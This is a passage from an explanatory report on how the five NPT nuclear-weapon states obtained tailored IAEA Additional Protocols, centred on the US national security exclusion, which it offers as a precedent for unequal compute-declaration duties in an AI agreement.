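# The Additional Protocols of the nuclear-weapon states and unequal declaration duties in an AI agreement

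## Why the nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols of their own

An Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, reporting and inspection. A state that signs a protocol already has a safeguards agreement, which deals mostly with nuclear material. The protocol adds declarations about related work, such as research, equipment manufacture and mining, and gives inspectors access to more places. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol (document INFCIRC/540), on 15 May 1997.

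According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. For 138 of them, the protocol must contain every measure in the Model Additional Protocol. The other six include the five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), each of which chose which measures to accept.

Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI would face a similar problem. Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers over huge amounts of data. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for these calculations, running for weeks or months. Because chips and the buildings that house them are much easier to count than software, people propose that states declare their computing power. But a few countries host most of it, and an agreement without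 them would achieve little. Drafters would have to decide whether those countries could fairly declare less than everyone else or should declare more. The protocols of the five nuclear-weapon states are a precedent for declaring less, and it matters how those states came to have them.

### The treaty's two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

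Because of the cutoff date, no other state can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. A state that tests its first bomb after that date remains a non-nuclear-weapon state, however large its arsenal grows. The size of a country's civil nuclear industry makes no difference either. The tiers are purely status-based, meaning that a state's duties depend on which named class it belongs to, and no change in the size of its arsenal or industry can move it to the other class.

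Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire them. Article III.1 requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Their only stated purpose is to verify that the state keeps its own promises under the treaty and does not divert material from peaceful uses to bombs.

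The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they never promised to do without nuclear weapons. If an inspector found bomb material outside the civil industry of one of them, it would not be a breach of the treaty. One can accept this reasoning and still think the treaty a bad bargain, but it leaves out the burdens that safeguards impose. Inspections cost money, take up plant operators' time and expose industrial secrets to outsiders, and these burdens fall on a civil power station in much the same way whether or not its government has nuclear weapons.

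Article III.2 bars every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards there. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore accepted a rule on their nuclear exports. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which gives the other states grounds for treating the inequality as temporary.

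### Comprehensive agreements, and offers from the five

A non-nuclear-weapon state meets its duty under Article III through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board approved the standard text for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it with the Model Additional Protocol. The state divides its nuclear plants into areas where it can measure everything that goes in and out, keeps a running account for each area, and reports the changes. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory. The difference between the account and the inventory is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the figures at agreed points inside the plants.

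Whether a state must accept safeguards depends on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, but among the states that must, how much inspection a plant gets depends on how much material it handles. The material is measured in effective kilograms. For plutonium, this is the ordinary weight, and for uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 5% therefore comes to 2.5 effective kilograms. If a plant holds or processes no more than five effective kilograms a year, the IAEA may make at most one routine inspection annually. For larger plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched beyond 5%, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the inventory or the annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The ceiling for these plants is never below 450 person-days, and for a plant with 900 effective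 kilograms it is 900.

In the late 1960s several industrialised non-nuclear-weapon states objected to bearing this burden alone. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, an article in the agency's bulletin by von Baeckmann, an adviser to its head of safeguards, lists their complaints as extra cost, a greater risk of industrial espionage and a threat to the confidentiality of contracts, none of which competitors in the United States or Britain would face.

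In a speech on 2 December 1967 for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was asking no country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Once safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". A British minister made a similar offer in the House of Commons two days later.

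These pledges led to the voluntary offer agreements. In such an agreement, a nuclear-weapon state offers some or all of its civil nuclear facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the purpose is to allay the fear that safeguards would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. In the preamble to its agreement, in force from 1978, the British government described itself as demonstrating that safeguards would cause no such disadvantage. The American agreement entered into force in 1980, the French in 1981, the Soviet in 1985 and the Chinese later.

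These agreements borrow most of their wording from INFCIRC/153 but serve a different purpose. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA verifies that nobody has diverted material to weapons. In a nuclear-weapon state, it verifies only that offered material has not left the civil side except as permitted by the agreement, which lets the state withdraw material at any time after giving notice. The offers also varied in scope. According to von Baeckmann, the British and American offers covered everything without direct national security significance, the French offer covered the material that France designated, and the Soviet offer covered a list of power stations and research reactors. The five states were therefore already used to writing their own terms before anyone thought of an Additional Protocol.

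Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states remained few. Early on, people in Vienna had suggested that the IAEA spend a fifth to a third of the effort needed for full safeguards at all civil plants in these states, but it never reached that level. In 1986, its inspectors visited nine facilities in the four states that then had agreements and spent about 900 person-days there, compared with about 7,400 in non-nuclear-weapon states.

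The nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols of their own mainly because safeguarding all their civil nuclear activities would have been too expensive. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs 2013) reports an internal IAEA calculation, made soon after 1993, that doing so in the five states would cost more than twice the agency's yearly safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering about 875 locations in the five and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with 8,200 for the agency's existing work. Safeguards at most individual plants would have achieved almost nothing, since the state could lawfully make bombs from other material. While Mohamed ElBaradei was director general, the agency told Hibbs that it would add safeguards in these states only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid.

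Von Baeckmann concedes that the offers make no direct contribution to non-proliferation but has "no doubt" that they helped persuade other states to accept safeguards, and cites the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty. The declaration is decent evidence that the promise mattered to at least one important state, but weaker evidence that the inspections did, because West Germany signed years before any took place. Hibbs is less impressed and thinks political and economic realities compromised Johnson's idea.

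### Iraq and the need for a wider declaration

Comprehensive agreements also had a gap, which became clear in Iraq. Iraq was a party to the treaty and had a comprehensive agreement in force, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme there. The programme had gone "virtually undetected" through years of regular visits to declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some of the work had taken place at inspected sites, in buildings next door to the ones that inspectors entered.

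Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, put most of the blame on the agreement rather than on the inspectors. The agreement confined routine access to agreed points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA very little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country. Even careful accounting of declared material cannot reveal material that was never declared.

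The agency's secretariat and its member states spent the next five years on remedies. Some needed no new authority, such as the Board's 1992 rule change requiring states to report the design of a new facility much earlier. Other measures went beyond the existing agreements because they concerned research without nuclear material, factories making equipment, or places with no declared nuclear role. The secretariat drafted a protocol in which states would grant the extra authority for these measures. In June 1996 the Board decided to set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to turn the draft into a text that states would sign.

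### What a state declares under Article 2

A state's expanded declaration is the information it gives under Article 2 of the Model Additional Protocol. Article 2.a lists ten categories, which people in the field cite by Roman numeral, and Article 2.b lists two more items. Article 3 sets the timing of the declaration.

| Article | What the state declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever it takes place, if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it or has it done on its behalf | Within 180 days of entry into force, then yearly updates |
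| 2.a.(ii) | Operating details of facilities and other places that customarily use nuclear material, where the IAEA expects a gain in effectiveness or efficiency and the state agrees | As the two sides agree |
| 2.a.(iii) | A description of every building on each nuclear site, its use and, if not obvious, its contents, with a map | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(iv) | The scale of operations at each place engaged in the manufacturing and other activities listed in Annex I, such as making enrichment equipment | Within 180 days, then yearly |
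| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines and uranium and thorium concentration plants: location, status, capacity and national output | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(vi) | Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment: stocks above set amounts (generally ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium), and exports and imports above those amounts for non-nuclear use | Stocks within 180 days, then yearly; trade yearly |
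| 2.a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from safeguards because of its small quantity or its non-nuclear use | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.a.(viii) | Location and further processing of waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 on which safeguards have ended | 180 days before processing; changes of location yearly |
| 2.a.(ix) | Each export of specified nuclear equipment and non-nuclear material; on request, confirmation of imports that another state has reported | Exports quarterly; confirmations within 60 days of a request |
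| 2.a.(x) | General plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the authorities have approved them | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain waste, using no nuclear material and with no state funding, authorisation or control | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities at places outside a nuclear site that the IAEA thinks may have a functional link to it, and who carries them out | On request |

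A state "shall provide" the information covered by Article 2.a, but need only "make every reasonable effort" to provide what Article 2.b covers. The drafters chose the weaker wording for 2.b because some governments doubted that their constitutions let them force private companies to report work that involves no nuclear material. Under Article 2.c, the IAEA can also ask a state to clarify anything in its declaration.

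Much of the table does not concern nuclear material. It covers research, factories, buildings, plans and trade in equipment, which are the means of producing material, along with the small amounts of material that ordinary accounting leaves out. An inventory of AI accelerators would be much the same kind of information, since it would describe what a state could do rather than what it had done. The equipment lists are shorter than they might have been, because limiting the cost to industry was one of the concessions needed to reach agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that neither annex contains dual-use items, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and that states must report exports but need only confirm imports.

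### Complementary access and managed access

Articles 4 to 7 let the IAEA check declarations through visits, called complementary access. The IAEA may not use these visits to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Each visit must have one of the purposes that Article 4 allows for that place.

Inspectors can selectively visit nuclear sites, mines and locations holding the material in categories (v) to (viii) to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity, and they don't need to suspect anything first. They may also visit a closed-down facility to confirm that it has closed. At research laboratories, equipment factories and the other places that a state declares under 2.a.(i), 2.a.(iv) and 2.b, the agency can seek access only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it, and it normally has to give the state a chance to explain first. The same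 conditions apply to places that the state did not declare, where inspectors begin by taking environmental samples, because traces of nuclear work linger on surfaces. If a state cannot provide access to a laboratory, a factory or an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, before access. The notice period is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, when they are already on a site for other work and ask to see another building there. That rule closely fits what happened in Iraq. Hibbs, in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*, warns against describing this access as a right of unlimited inspection, and the limits on its permitted purposes support that warning.

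Managed access protects the state being inspected. The state can ask for arrangements during a visit, such as covering a piece of equipment, on three grounds: to stop the spread of information that would help someone build a bomb, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to guard commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. National security in general is not one of the grounds, so a non-nuclear-weapon state cannot keep inspectors out of a secret military laboratory for that reason alone.

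The European Union told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that a comprehensive agreement together with an Additional Protocol is "the current verification standard" under the treaty (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

### The negotiation of 1996 and 1997

The secretariat wrote its first three drafts of the protocol only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. This left out the five nuclear-weapon states, and also left out India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba, whose older agreements covered only particular items and plants. India had told the Board in March 1995 that it did not want the new measures applied to it. The nuclear-weapon states were also reluctant. When Committee 24 discussed the protocol's title in October 1996, most states wanted a neutral one that could fit any safeguards agreement, but the nuclear-weapon states and India wanted it to refer only to comprehensive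 agreements.

The committee's summary records are the main source for what happened next, and Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) based the second volume of the Brookhaven history on them. The records make the public argument clear enough, but they omit the private talks in which the five nuclear-weapon states worked out their common position.

Egypt made the most demanding proposal. In July 1996 it asked for the preamble to say that safeguards, including the new protocol, should apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". Many delegations welcomed this, but Rosenthal and colleagues observe that speakers who called for universality often didn't make clear what they meant. It could mean that every state should eventually accept the whole protocol, or only that every state should accept some of it, with the five and the others choosing the parts that suited their agreements.

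Spain argued that hidden material could by definition exist only in states with comprehensive agreements, since only they had promised to put everything under safeguards. But finding it there required help from other countries, which therefore had to carry out whatever measures applied to them. The five nuclear-weapon states could contribute even though there was no violation to look for on their own territory. For example, a report that a company had exported centrifuge parts is useful to inspectors in the country that received them. Spain suggested separate model protocols for the states without comprehensive agreements, which the committee would examine and the Board approve. It later proposed footnotes marking the articles that did not apply to nuclear-weapon states. Either proposal would have let the members as a whole write down what the five owed, but neither was adopted.

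In October 1996 Belgium proposed a foreword that let each of the five nuclear-weapon states name the measures it could accept, so long as these did not conflict with its promise in Article I not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France supported the proposal in whole or in part, as did Germany, Japan, Australia and several others. China opposed it, as did India, which wanted the text to exclude states like itself altogether. Brazil objected that the approach amounted to picking and choosing. This was the proposal's main weakness, because Article I was the only test it gave the five for choosing measures. Rosenthal and colleagues also list Brazil among the supporters, so its delegation may have liked the idea of a foreword but not what Belgium put in it.

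Article I gives the five nuclear-weapon states a real reason to withhold some information from the IAEA, whose inspectors come from many countries. A nuclear-weapon state that described its weapons laboratories to inspectors in detail, or walked them through a warhead plant, might give them knowledge that Article I forbids it to share. A non-nuclear-weapon state that complies with the treaty has no such laboratories to describe. This reason for withholding information applies to work connected with weapons, but hardly to a uranium mine.

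#### The joint text of the five

By January 1997 most of the five nuclear-weapon states had decided to accept some measures. One reason was that acceptance of the protocol by important non-nuclear-weapon states, above all Germany and Japan, had come to depend on what the nuclear-weapon states would do. Germany and Japan had large civil nuclear industries, so the new duties would affect them more than most countries.

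The committee's chairman addressed this at the start of the January session. As the chairman understood it, the five nuclear-weapon states had been consulting on which measures they would adopt and how to ensure that commitments on both sides went ahead with "a certain degree of parallelism". They would present their positions to the Board before it decided on the protocol. This gave the other states some leverage, because they would not have to approve a text and risk learning afterwards that the five intended to do little.

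Britain then presented wording that all five had agreed on. It asked the director general of the IAEA to negotiate agreements with the nuclear-weapon states, containing the measures that each state had identified as able to contribute to the protocol's non-proliferation aims and as consistent with Article I. This improved on Belgium's sentence by requiring each measure to serve a purpose. The British delegate said the five would go no further than this wording, and the United States added that attempts to improve it would fail. France explained that the agreements would differ, as the voluntary offers already did, because some of the five kept civil and military work apart while in others the two overlapped. Russia had earlier argued that monitoring the vast number of nuclear facilities in the five would be enormously expensive.

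Most non-nuclear-weapon states found the text acceptable, but some disliked letting the nuclear-weapon states choose their own measures. Australia proposed two amendments. One would have had each nuclear-weapon state identify its measures "in consultation with the Agency", so that the IAEA could say which ones it would find most useful. The other added the words "and efficiency" to the aims that a measure might serve.

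Both went into the chairman's next draft, where the consultation phrase became "after consultations with the Agency". China and Russia asked for its deletion, while France at first wanted to keep it. By the committee's last meetings, the United States, Britain, France and Japan had all said they could accept the deletion. Australia still wanted to keep the phrase, explaining that it expressed a hope that the five nuclear-weapon states would take the agency's technical views into account as far as possible. The chairman's text of 2 April 1997 left it out. Japan was disappointed, but noted that the IAEA could always start consultations itself. Mexico asked for the phrase to be restored, and the chairman called it useful but not essential.

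China also wanted to remove "and efficiency", but the United States, Japan, Britain and France objected and the words stayed. They cover steps such as approving inspectors and issuing their visas promptly, and more generally any measure that saves the agency money. All five nuclear-weapon states could accept this Australian amendment, which gave them one more aim to choose from. But two of them would not accept Australia's proposal that they consult the agency when choosing, although the agency could not have overruled them.

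#### The foreword and the vote

The final foreword divides states into three groups. Protocols for states with comprehensive agreements "shall contain all of the measures" in the model. Protocols for the nuclear-weapon states contain the measures that "each nuclear-weapon State has identified as capable of contributing" to the protocol's non-proliferation and efficiency aims when applied to that state. The state must also have identified these measures as consistent with its obligations under Article I. Other states take on whatever measures they are prepared to accept.

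The word "identified" matters because it lets each state apply the rule's two tests, usefulness and consistency with Article I, to itself. Both tests are reasonable. The director general negotiates the agreement, and the Board has to approve it, as it does every safeguards agreement. In principle the Board could refuse a protocol it thought too limited, but it would be turning down a voluntary contribution and getting nothing in its place, since no nuclear-weapon state has a duty to conclude a protocol. The agency can state its views, as Japan said, but the state can ignore them.

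Spain's argument goes some way towards showing that the five nuclear-weapon states should not have had the same duties as everyone else, since a search for hidden material makes little sense in a country that may lawfully hide it. But it does not follow that each of the five should have drawn up its own shorter list of duties, and Spain had itself proposed ways for the committee to do this. The five were able to choose their own duties because the other states wanted their participation more than they wanted a say in its terms.

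The committee finished on 3 April 1997. It included the chairman's statement about parallelism in its report and recommended that the Board take the statement into account. Japan, supported by Germany, said it attached great importance to the phrase and to the assurance that the Board would decide in light of what the five nuclear-weapon states were offering.

On 15 May the Board met in special session, and by arrangement each of the five nuclear-weapon states said what it would accept. The offers ranged from that of the United States, which covered the entire protocol except where direct national security was at stake, to those of Russia and China, which covered dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states and allowed no complementary access. The Board took note of the statements and approved the Model Additional Protocol without change. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that there would have been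 no consensus without those commitments. This seems right, given how firmly Germany and Japan had tied the protocol to commitments from the five. It also means that the offers achieved much of their political purpose that day, before any of the five had submitted a declaration.

The five nuclear-weapon states had accepted only a loose obligation to act to some degree in parallel, with no set date. According to Hibbs, China brought its protocol into force in 2002, Britain and France in 2004, and Russia in 2007. The United States, which had promised the most, followed in 2009.

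## The United States: every declaration category, with a national security exclusion

The US protocol reproduces the whole Model Additional Protocol, including every declaration category in Article 2 and the rules on visits. It also adds two clauses to Article 1. No other nuclear-weapon state accepted the full Model text. The US protocol (INFCIRC/288/Add.1) supplements the country's voluntary offer agreement, *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*, and the IAEA lists it under that agreement.

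Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, exempts the United States from applying the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated locations or information. The phrase repeats President Johnson's 1967 pledge. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access on the same ground, and non-nuclear-weapon states have neither right.

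### How the exclusion works

Article 1.b does not specify who decides whether the exclusion applies. The United States stated its position in a letter that Kenneth Brill, its ambassador to the IAEA, sent to the agency's director general on 30 April 2002. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) reprints the letter. Brill wrote that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both clauses, that it alone would decide whether to use them, and that it did not have to justify its decision to anyone. The IAEA did not reply. Officials and committee staff looked for signs of a negative reaction in Vienna and found none.

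Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the committee that any US agency with a security interest in a site could invoke the exclusion before or during an inspection, even if another agency ran the site. For example, the Defense Department could close a building at an Energy Department laboratory to inspectors who were already on their way to it.

The Defense Department planned to apply the exclusion to all its own facilities. Esper said the United States would generally not declare any site that the department had ever owned or operated, or other places with sensitive defence work. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, add that the exclusion covers research funded from the defence budget and contractors' plants that do critical defence work.

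Sites that mix civil and defense work are harder to handle. More than 500 laboratories, universities, fuel plants and factories that might have to admit inspectors could also be doing work for the Defense Department. At such a site, officials first consider whether managed access would hide the sensitive part. If it would, they can declare the civil work and let inspectors see it; otherwise they use the exclusion. A side agreement signed with the protocol gives examples of what they may do during a visit: remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

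The exclusion also keeps some unclassified work out of the declaration. Brill wrote that the United States would declare only unclassified activities where it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. The committee asked why it would not declare all unclassified activities, including those it could not open to visits. The administration answered that it would then have to refuse any IAEA requests to visit those activities, which would undermine its efforts to persuade other countries to accept the protocol. This makes diplomatic sense, but it also means that most refusals happen while officials are drafting the declaration, when the IAEA cannot see them.

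The committee also asked what "direct national security significance" meant, and whether it covered only the nuclear weapons complex. The published report omits the answer. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the weapons complex, assured senators that "it's not a national inconvenience exemption". Senators saw the principles for applying the exclusion in a classified study, but the public cannot tell what its limits are.

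#### Screening a site

Before declaring a site with possible security interests, the government does a vulnerability assessment, a study of what an inspector could learn there and how to prevent it. The Energy Department expected to send about ten engineers to a site for five working days, at an average cost of $220,000. The U.S. Code requires the president to repeat such assessments at least every five years at all places open to inspection under the protocol. After the assessments, agencies review the combined list. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), the Defense Department took part in this review before the first list went to the White House and Congress.

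The US government also screens inspectors. In the decade before the 2004 hearing, it rejected about ten of the people the IAEA proposed, and it told the agency that it would not accept anyone from a country it regarded as a state sponsor of terrorism. Non-nuclear-weapon states can reject inspectors too, so this is not a special privilege.

The United States restricts environmental sampling more tightly, because a swab can reveal work even when the equipment is covered. Brill's letter ruled out sampling at every current or former weapons production site. Elsewhere, the U.S. Code allows sampling at a particular location only if it would help the IAEA find undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state and would not expose anything of direct national security significance.

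### From signature to entry into force

The IAEA's Board approved the US protocol on 11 June 1998, and the two sides signed it the next day. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002. The Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing in January 2004 and approved a resolution of ratification 19 to 0 on 4 March. The full Senate gave its consent the same month, according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004), a report in the *Nonproliferation Review*.

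The resolution contained two conditions and eight understandings. The conditions concerned preparation. Before completing ratification, the president had to certify that certain things would be in place within 180 days of that step:

- regulations on the use of the exclusion, consistent with the classified principles
- guidance for government agencies on managed access
- security and counterintelligence training at sensitive sites on the list
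- the vulnerability assessments needed for the first declaration

The understandings had more influence on how the protocol would work in practice. One made Brill's letter the standard for carrying out the protocol. Another required the president to notify Congress before adding most kinds of location to the declaration, and to certify that the addition would not harm national security. Congress then had 60 days to block the addition by joint resolution. To remove a location for security reasons, the president only had to give notice with an explanation. Other understandings ruled out giving the IAEA secret weapons data and called for yearly reports on efforts to get other countries to adopt protocols.

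The Senate did not require the president to send its conditions and understandings to the IAEA. They governed relations between the Senate and the president, so the agency had not agreed to them.

Parts of the protocol also needed a domestic law, since the government had to collect data from companies and take inspectors onto private property. Congress passed the law in December 2006. In the U.S. Code's *Findings*, it gave as its reasons that accepting the protocol is completely voluntary for the United States, may encourage other countries to conclude protocols, and opens American civil nuclear activities to the same inspections as those of non-nuclear-weapon states. Congress also stated that the United States would not declare, or allow inspection of, anything with direct national security significance. It wrote Brill's letter into the findings.

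The law also gives private sites some protection. Under the US Code, the US government must authorise every visit, and staff of the environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies may not join a visit to private premises. This keeps officials who might fine a company for something else out of its nuclear inspections. An executive order in February 2008 assigned the work to departments and authorised the Commerce Department to seek warrants. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its reporting rules on 31 October 2008.

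The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, more than ten years after signature. Uribe and colleagues suggest that the time needed to prepare sites for visits may explain the delay. Brooks had told the Senate that the United States would not let the protocol take effect until it was ready, which supports this explanation. But almost four years passed between signature and the president's submission of the protocol to the Senate, and more than two and a half between the Senate's consent and the law.

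### An example, with no search for American bombs

The protocol's purpose in the United States cannot be to find hidden nuclear work, because the country told the IAEA that it has undeclared nuclear material and will continue to have it. The administration said in written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the protocol was not meant to let the agency verify that the American declaration was complete. Questions about "completeness" could concern only the civil activities that the United States had to report.

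The main purpose of the US protocol was to set an example. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation in the negotiations, recalled that Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain led the opposition to strong provisions, arguing that the United States had little credibility in asking for measures it would not accept itself. He credited President Clinton's offer to accept the whole protocol with breaking the deadlock. Wulf had an obvious interest in presenting the offer as decisive, but the position that Germany and Japan took in Committee 24 supports his account.

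The example the United States set was partly commercial, as it had been with the voluntary offer. On paper, the protocol treats purely civil businesses largely the same as their counterparts in other countries, and the national security exclusion does not cover commercial secrets. Peter Lichtenbaum, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the committee that the United States had no more right than other countries to reduce the burden on industry or protect confidential business information.

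The US government can leave an American factory with a sensitive defence contract out of the declaration altogether, so the factory avoids both the paperwork and the visits. A German or Japanese competitor with a similar contract has to rely on managed access under the ordinary rules. Perhaps 500 sites in the United States do both civilian and military work, which makes this a sizeable exception to equal treatment, although it exists for security rather than commercial reasons.

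The protocol was also meant to help the IAEA do its work in other countries. Brill wrote that American information and access would help the agency develop "procedures, tools and techniques" for detecting undeclared activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Wulf expected the agency to read the US declaration mainly for clues about those states, and thought reports of equipment exports and joint nuclear projects would be the most useful. The IAEA could use the information and access in both ways without learning anything about American weapons.

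### What the United States declared, and the visits it expected

Under the older voluntary offer, the United States had made about 245 facilities available, but the IAEA had inspected only 19 of them between 1981 and early 2004. Since 1993, every inspection had been at the US government's request, to verify material it no longer needed for weapons. Senator Joe Biden, who supported the new protocol, called the old offer "more symbolic than real".

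The State Department estimated in 2004 that the protocol could bring the number of sites to about 1,775. More than half would be abandoned uranium mines, which inspectors would probably never visit. Figures that the Congressional Budget Office collected from the agencies add up to the same total.

| Sites that the IAEA might be able to visit (2004 estimates) | Number |
|---|---|
| Energy Department facilities already available under the voluntary offer | 35 |
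| Facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and already available | 210 |
| Further facilities licensed by the commission | 30 |
| Other commercial sites | about 500 |
| Abandoned uranium mines | about 1,000 |

The budget office expected twelve extra visits a year. IAEA inspectors already came to the United States every month to check four sites, and the office assumed that they would add one commercial site to each trip. At about $20,000 each, the extra visits would cost $240,000 a year. The office estimated that US agencies would spend $10 million to $15 million a year preparing for inspections, mostly to protect national security and company secrets. This was roughly 40 to 60 times the cost of the inspections themselves. The estimate of twelve visits may have been too high, since the administration had told the committee that an inspection under the protocol was very unlikely.

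The first declaration was due within 180 days of entry into force, by 5 July 2009, and Congress had to receive the list of sites at least 60 days earlier. President Barack Obama sent Congress the draft on 5 May. Obama (2009) noted in the covering letter that the IAEA classified the document as "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", while the United States regarded it as sensitive but unclassified. Two days later, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the document on its website.

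The document was 266 pages long, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. It listed hundreds of civilian sites and activities. Uribe and colleagues mention several research institutions, especially the Energy Department's national laboratories, that the voluntary offer had not put under safeguards. SC Magazine's *List of U.S. nuclear facilities inadvertently posted on website* quotes an Associated Press story in which an unnamed Energy Department official said that none of the sites was directly part of the weapons infrastructure.

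The auditors concluded that the release had not damaged national security and that the sites needed no extra protection. They still recommended tighter procedures to keep such lists from the public, which the Federation of American Scientists found puzzling in *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*. The finding of no damage suggests that the screening had worked. It also weakens the case for secrecy, and IPFM argues that other countries should let the IAEA publish their lists too. Publication would be especially useful when a country decides for itself what to exclude, because outside experts could compare the list with what they already know and ask about the gaps.

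The United States must send the IAEA the previous year's additions, deletions and other changes to the list by 15 May each year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Does the exclusion empty the commitment?

The national security exclusion lets the United States suspend its commitments whenever it likes, without giving reasons, so they hardly bind it. Critics can point out that the United States decides what counts as national security, keeps its definition secret, can leave out parts of its civil programme and can stop a visit that has already begun. Uribe and colleagues, who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, accept that the exclusion could in theory restrict the protocol to a few convenient sites or block complementary access entirely. They call the clause unique to the United States, although they note that Russia's protocol has a similar one.

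They reply that the full text lets the United States keep widening its declarations. Every category already applies, so officials can add a newly cleared laboratory in the next yearly update. If the protocol had left out research or equipment manufacture, adding them would take an amendment and another Senate vote. The full text also makes declaration the default for civil sites, so a department needs a security reason to keep one out, and Brooks's remark about inconvenience shows that officials understood that they needed one.

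This reply is correct about the text but too optimistic about the procedure. Officials can remove sites from the list as well as add them, and the Senate made adding them harder. The president must certify that an addition is safe and Congress can block it, while a removal on security grounds needs only a notice and an explanation. Incentives inside the government also favour caution, since an official may expose a secret by declaring too much but will probably face no consequences for declaring too little. An AI version of the exclusion would have the same bias unless its drafters required departments to justify what they left out.

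The 2009 draft is better evidence than either argument. The United States listed hundreds of sites and spent years and millions of dollars preparing them for visits, which it would not have done if it had wanted an empty commitment. It made a substantial declaration of its civil industry despite the exclusion. But another administration could shorten the list drastically, and the IAEA could not show that it had broken the protocol. Other countries therefore cannot rely on the American declaration in the way that the United States relies on theirs, though they can still learn a good deal from it.

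Wulf was less worried about the exclusion than about the articles that the United States shares with everyone else. No non-nuclear-weapon state has the exclusion, so none can cite American use of it as a precedent, but all of them have the same rules on questions, notice and access. Wulf advised officials to ask, before using any of these rules to limit an inspection, whether they would want Iran to do the same. Brill's letter already came close to claiming a limit that the United States would not want Iran to claim. The Model Additional Protocol lets the IAEA seek access before asking for an explanation if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and Brill wrote that the United States foresaw no circumstances in which the agency would need to do so in the United States. Brill based this on the country's status as a nuclear-weapon state, which limits the letter's use as a precedent, but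 the protocol itself does not distinguish between nuclear-weapon states and others.

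## The United Kingdom and France: declarations tied to non-nuclear-weapon states, with limited inspection

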